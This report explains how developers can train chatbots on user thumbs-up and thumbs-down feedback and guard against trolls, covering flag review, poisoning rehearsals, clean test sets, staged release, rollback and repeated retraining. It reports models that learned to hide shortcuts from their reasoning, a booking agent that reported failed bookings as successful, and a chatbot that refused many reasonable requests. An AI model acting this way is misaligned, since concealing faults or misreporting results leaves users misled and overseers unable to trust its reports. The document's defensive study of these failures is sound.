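A penalty can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault while continuing to commit it. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

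Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a drop from 89 to 80, even though the silent ones had become about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from only one pair of runs. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and uses this case to explain why.

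Even if the reasoning is left out of the training, a penalty on the final answer may still change it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early experiments with simple tasks, reports that a model penalised for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

Users normally flag final answers, so thumbs-down training could teach a chatbot to hide a fault instead of fixing it. Suppose a chatbot can't open a document, guesses at its contents and admits that it guessed. Users will probably flag the answer. Training might teach the chatbot not to guess, but leaving out the admission is a smaller change, and users who can't tell that it guessed will stop complaining. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a booking agent similarly learned to report failed bookings as successful.

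The reviewer of such a flag should therefore record the underlying fault separately from the chatbot's admission of it. The developer can then train on an answer that says the document wouldn't open and asks the user to paste the text. To test the retrained chatbot, the developer should give it documents that won't open and check what it does, because counting its admissions would miss the times it guesses without saying so.

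### Choosing what to do with a flag

To decide how to use a thumbs-down, a developer can estimate whether it is right, then check what the chatbot would probably say instead.

| Action | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Ignore it in training | The user's record or the answer itself suggests a false flag, or the complaint reflects a personal preference |
| Review it | The flag may be right and the fault could matter, or many flags concern the same subject |
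| Replace the answer | A reviewer has confirmed the fault, and the chatbot's other likely answers are also bad |
| Penalise the answer | A reviewer or a well-tested reward model has confirmed the fault, and most of the chatbot's other likely answers are good |

By default, developers should have people review flags for serious faults, because an average flag is weak evidence. If flags are right 51% of the time, as in the BlenderBot 3 audit, and three people judge each one at 20 cents per judgement, checking 100 flags costs $60 and confirms about 51 faults, or about $1.20 per confirmed fault. Most products will collect too many flags to review them all, so developers can start with the subjects where mistakes do the most harm and leave minor, isolated complaints out of training.

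To choose between replacing a wrong answer and penalising it, the developer can have the chatbot answer the same question ten more times. If eight of the new answers give the right date, a small penalty on the original answer will probably help, and the right answers can serve as good examples. If most give other wrong dates, the reviewer should write a correction. If nobody can establish the right date, the developer can replace the answer with a statement that the chatbot isn't sure, and penalise the chatbot for saying this when it can answer the question.

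Any penalty should use a loss that fades as the flagged response becomes less likely, and training should include good responses on the same subject. After a small update, the developer should ask the model the same question again, along with related ones. If the flagged response gave a wrong date and the model now gives a different wrong date, a stronger penalty would make matters worse. The developer should instead go back to the earlier version and train it on the right answer.

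## Testing and releasing the retrained model

Even if the retrained chatbot now gives the right date for the bridge, its other answers may have gotten worse. To find out, the developer needs to test it on other questions and try it with a few real users. The developer also needs a way to undo the update.

### Tests that users can't influence

A clean evaluation set is a collection of test cases that trusted reviewers judge and the developer never trains on. The questions can come from real conversations, but users' ratings don't affect the reviewers' judgments. The developer should also cap the number of questions from any one account, so that trolls can't fill the test with their own.

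Clicks make poor test labels even without trolls. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured improvement = true improvement · (1 − 2e)

About 30% of the clicks in the BlenderBot 3 audit were wrong. If test labels were wrong that often, a five-point improvement in accuracy would look like two points, and the developer would need about six times as many examples to detect it.

Nie and colleagues saw something similar with paid annotators, when a reward model's four-point gain didn't show up on labels from single annotators. They also trained a reward model that reads both responses in a pair together. Its accuracy rose by only 1.5 points on one random annotator's labels, but by 5.8 points on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

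Using only examples with unanimous labels leaves out the cases that people find hard. A developer could keep a separate set of these cases and have experts decide their labels.

Test sets also go out of date. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, was right on 72.5% of test pairs from its latest training batch, but on only 56–58% of pairs from three later batches. It therefore makes sense to keep one test set unchanged for comparing versions and to add a new one for each release.

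If questions about a certain politician make up 0.5% of the test, and the share of good answers to them falls from 90% to 50%, the overall score drops by only 0.2 points. Subjects that trolls are likely to target therefore need their own tests, with a few hundred questions each.

### Rehearsing an attack

A test that finds no problems can show that the latest feedback did no obvious damage, but not how many more false ratings would have caused damage. To find out, the developer can copy the training data, add ratings from simulated trolls, and repeat the whole process, including the filters. For comparison, another copy should get the same number of honest ratings. The developer then adds more false ratings until the chatbot's behaviour changes.

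Ju and colleagues did a simple version of this with their safety classifier. As they raised the share of false labels from zero to 50%, the classifier's error rose steadily from 4% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Since the damage may grow gradually, the developer should decide beforehand how much is acceptable.

The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the method. The developer starts with 30,000 real ratings, adds between 100 and 3,000 from one type of troll, and tests each retrained chatbot on 400 questions per subject area. A drop in score of at least seven percentage points counts as damage, because the random choice of questions would rarely cause a drop that large.

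| Simulated trolls (illustrative) | Test questions | Good answers with no trolls | 100 ratings | 300 ratings | 1,000 ratings | 3,000 ratings | Lowest damaging dose tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: reverse most ratings | All subjects | 90% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 80% | 3,000 |
| Master: reverse ratings of hard answers | Hard questions | 70% | 70% | 68% | 61% | 52% | 1,000 |
| Lazy: click mostly at random | All subjects | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 87% | None |
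| Safe: like everything | All subjects | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% | None |
| Unsafe: flag everything | All subjects | 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 78% | 3,000 |
| Gaslight: like only fluent false answers | Hard questions | 70% | 69% | 66% | 58% | 45% | 1,000 |
| Group flagging good answers about one politician | That politician | 90% | 81% | 64% | 40% | 31% | 100 |

In this example, 1,000 ratings from standard trolls do little harm to the model, but 100 from the group with a single target are enough to harm it. The developer would next test fewer than 100 ratings from that group, then either lower the cap on ratings per account or leave ratings of political answers out of training until reviewers have checked them.

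Training varies from run to run, so the developer should repeat the runs near the amount of troll feedback that damages the model. Most other runs could use a smaller, cheaper model, as long as the developer tests the most worrying cases on the full-size chatbot. Testing mixtures of trolls would also be worthwhile, since a real product will attract several kinds at once.

A rehearsal covers only the attacks the developer has thought of. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave harmfully.

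### Whether offline scores predict live results

Developers would like to predict how users will react to a new version before exposing them to it. Han and colleagues tested how well their heart reward model could do this. For each of ten earlier models, they averaged the reward model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful.

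Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that would lower this score, and checking separately for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. The two chatbots they trained on hearts scored 18% and 33% higher than the baseline version. Live hearts rose more for the second, but it was also noticeably less helpful, so the separate checks are essential.

None of the ten earlier models had been trained directly on the heart score. Training on a score can make it less reliable. A reward model learns from responses that earlier versions of the chatbot wrote, so as training pushes the chatbot toward responses unlike those, a high score is more likely to be a mistake.

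Nie and colleagues think this is what went wrong with version 12 of their chatbot. One offline measure was the win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's response higher than the old one's. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, above the 50–65% of successful versions, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers.

In the live test, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbot during the week, rose by just 0.05%. Engagement depth, which measures how much they used it if they used it at all, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since tried to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and increased engagement again.

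One failed version is weak evidence for a limit of exactly 65%, and a developer with a different reward model would need to find its own limit. The disagreement between the two win rates seems a more useful warning because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. A developer can also keep one measure out of training, such as trusted reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of answers. Higher engagement alone wouldn't be enough, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them.

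### Releasing in stages

Nie and colleagues deploy a model only after it has passed automated tests and a review by a red team, which tries to provoke harmful responses. They then typically give the new version to a random 10% of users for a week, while another 10% keep the old one. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar sequence for customer-service agents. The developer writes simulated test cases from the company's latest policies and freezes them, inspects the results offline, and requires a minimum combined score. A live comparison and a person's approval follow.

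Releasing the model to fewer users first limits the harm from rare failures that earlier tests missed. If reviewers find no seriously harmful answers in a random sample of n, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or one in 1,000 for a sample of 3,000. At that rate, a product that gives a million answers a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones daily, while a trial with 1% of its traffic would produce about ten.

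Randomly assigning accounts to the two versions also gives each roughly the same share of trolls. This keeps the comparison fair only if trolls can't tell which version they have, so the developer shouldn't label the new one. A one-week test may be too short to show whether the model really improved or users were just curious about the change.

### The final test of BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge responses from the full-size BlenderBot 3x, which has 175 billion parameters, to 213 conversations kept out of the reward model's training. Members of the public then chatted with the final version, and the researchers compared their clicks with users' clicks on the old version.

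| | BlenderBot 3 | After one training round | After two rounds | After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers: good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Crowdworkers: nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Crowdworkers: inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Live users: thumbs-up | 2.12% | – | – | 3.47% |
| Live users: thumbs-down | 1.63% | – | – | 1.40% |

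The crowdworkers' judgments are good evidence that the chatbot improved. Some of the reported error rates are as low as 0.2%, which implies at least 400 responses per model, and a nine-point rise would be very unlikely to happen by chance with that many. But the researchers chose conversations that had been safe so far, so this test shows little about how the chatbot handled hostile users.

The live test covered only 957 conversations. If they were as long as those in the earlier deployment and split equally between the two models, each model wrote about 5,800 messages, and the old model got about 95 flags and the new one about 81. The change in the flag rate could then plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.67 percentage points to a rise of 0.21, so the test can't show whether flags really became rarer.

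The rise in thumbs-up is more convincing, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.95 points. Both ranges assume that messages are independent, although one user may click many times. Even if this doubled the uncertainty, the plausible rise in thumbs-up would still be about 0.15 to 2.55 points.

Xu and colleagues would have needed roughly 7,300 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.63% to 1.40%. Rarer signals require far more data. Han and colleagues gave each version of their chatbot at least a million prompts and could still only just distinguish a 9.7% rise in hearts from chance.

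The reasons for the flags also changed. Off-topic flags fell from 0.67% of messages to 0.30%, but nonsensical flags rose from 0.38% to 0.52% and repetition flags from 0.15% to 0.26%. By the same estimate, repetition flags rose from about nine to 15, a difference that may be due to chance. Those messages are still worth checking, because the researchers had added rules to catch repetition during training.

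Even with a large sample, fewer flags wouldn't prove that a chatbot had improved. In the BlenderBot 3 audit, users flagged about 6% of bad messages and 1.2% of good ones. At those rates, if 18% of messages are bad, the overall flag rate is 2.1%. Suppose 20% of a new version's messages are bad, but they are more convincing, so users flag only 4% of them. If users still flag 1.2% of good messages, the overall flag rate falls to 1.8% even though the chatbot has become worse.

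A large improvement can also reduce flags only slightly, because users still flag some good answers. Crowdworkers' ratings showed the share of bad responses falling from 14.7% to 5.6%. At the audit's flagging rates, that would lower flags from about 1.9% to 1.5% of messages, a fall of 23%. Xu and colleagues observed a 14% fall, which is compatible with this estimate but also with no change.

### Rolling back and removing one user's data

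The developer should decide before the release what would trigger a rollback, such as a certain number of confirmed harmful answers. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to explain away bad results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a simple example of a rollback rule, in which a system that revises its own instructions restores the last version that worked if a revision fails three times.

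To roll back a release, the developer has to restore the old model together with its system prompt and safety filters. Developers should practise this, since OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. They should also label feedback on the withdrawn version, or the next training run may use complaints about faults that the restored version doesn't have.

Restoring an old version doesn't help if it learned from the same troll. The developer therefore needs a record of which ratings went into each version, and with what weight. The developer can also use this record to remove the data of an honest user who requests it.

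Deleting a user's ratings from the database doesn't change the models already trained. Suppose the user's 40 ratings helped train a reward model, which then scored 200,000 responses for training the chatbot. To remove the ratings' influence completely, the developer has to retrain the reward model without them, score the responses again, and retrain the chatbot from a copy saved before the ratings influenced it. If any of the 200,000 responses come from the user's own conversations, the developer has to remove those too.

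Retraining is expensive, so a developer might wait until the next scheduled retraining to remove harmless data, and retrain immediately only after an attack. Removal is much easier if each version starts from the same base model, because the developer can leave the data out when training the next version. Published data are harder to withdraw, since other people may have downloaded copies.

### Errors over repeated rounds

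Each release brings new feedback for the next round of training, so a mistake in one round can affect later rounds. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would build up or correct themselves, and later experiments have found both.

Nie and colleagues saw faults appear and fade over 15 versions of their chatbot. In internal tests, the share of reasonable requests it refused rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% by version 15. They call the process self-correcting, but it depended on people who noticed the faults and changed the training data. When emojis became too common, for example, the team revised its instructions to annotators.

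*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a small model and simulated annotators. Each round involved collecting new preferences, training a new reward model and retraining the chatbot. Overoptimisation, where the reward score rises without a matching gain in real quality, tended to shrink over the rounds but hadn't disappeared by the end. Most methods improved little after the third round.

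Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the chatbot from the same base model each round was reliable but limited how far training could go. Chatbots trained further from an earlier round's version often failed to recover from early mistakes.

False approval did more damage in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), where small models learned from simulated users. Each day, a model attempted tasks such as finding a product in an online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year.

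One judge was a separate model that read the users' reactions. An early version mistook polite remarks for approval when users had given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. But it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 the models trained with it were doing no better than models that judged their own work.

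Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the final result tended to be lower when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (correlation −0.81). In a customer-service test, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the model, because customers couldn't see whether it had done what they asked. Kongsilp used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and retrained them far more often than most developers would, so larger chatbots may be less fragile. The experiment still suggests that developers should check thumbs-up clicks as carefully as flags when users can't see the outcome.

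A steady supply of trusted examples can stop errors from growing without limit as a model is repeatedly retrained. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data stabilises this process, even when earlier models wrote most of the remaining data. However, the resulting model can still repeat falsehoods it learned from trolls.

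Suppose that in every round, a share a of the examples on some subject is trusted, a share t repeats a false claim that trolls have promoted, and the previous version of the chatbot wrote the rest. If each version reproduces its training data exactly, the false claim's share of the answers approaches

t / (a + t)

If a is 10% and t is 1%, the false claim appears in 1% of answers after one round, 6% after ten rounds and eventually 9%. Raising a, the trusted share, to 30% would limit it to about 3%. If the developer instead blocked all new false examples and kept a at 10%, the claim would become a tenth less common each round.

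*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested malicious preferences in image generators. The researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own images, selected using preference labels, and corrupted the labels on 20% of the pairs. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model. The experiment used images rather than conversations, but the result fits the calculation, because the real data didn't remove the source of the false preferences.

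Gradual damage is also easy to miss if the developer compares each version only with the one before. A test that can't detect drops smaller than three points would probably pass ten successive versions that each lose one point, although the last would be ten points worse than the original. The developer should compare every candidate with both the first version and the current one, using the same clean questions. The same reviewers should judge all the answers without knowing which version produced them.
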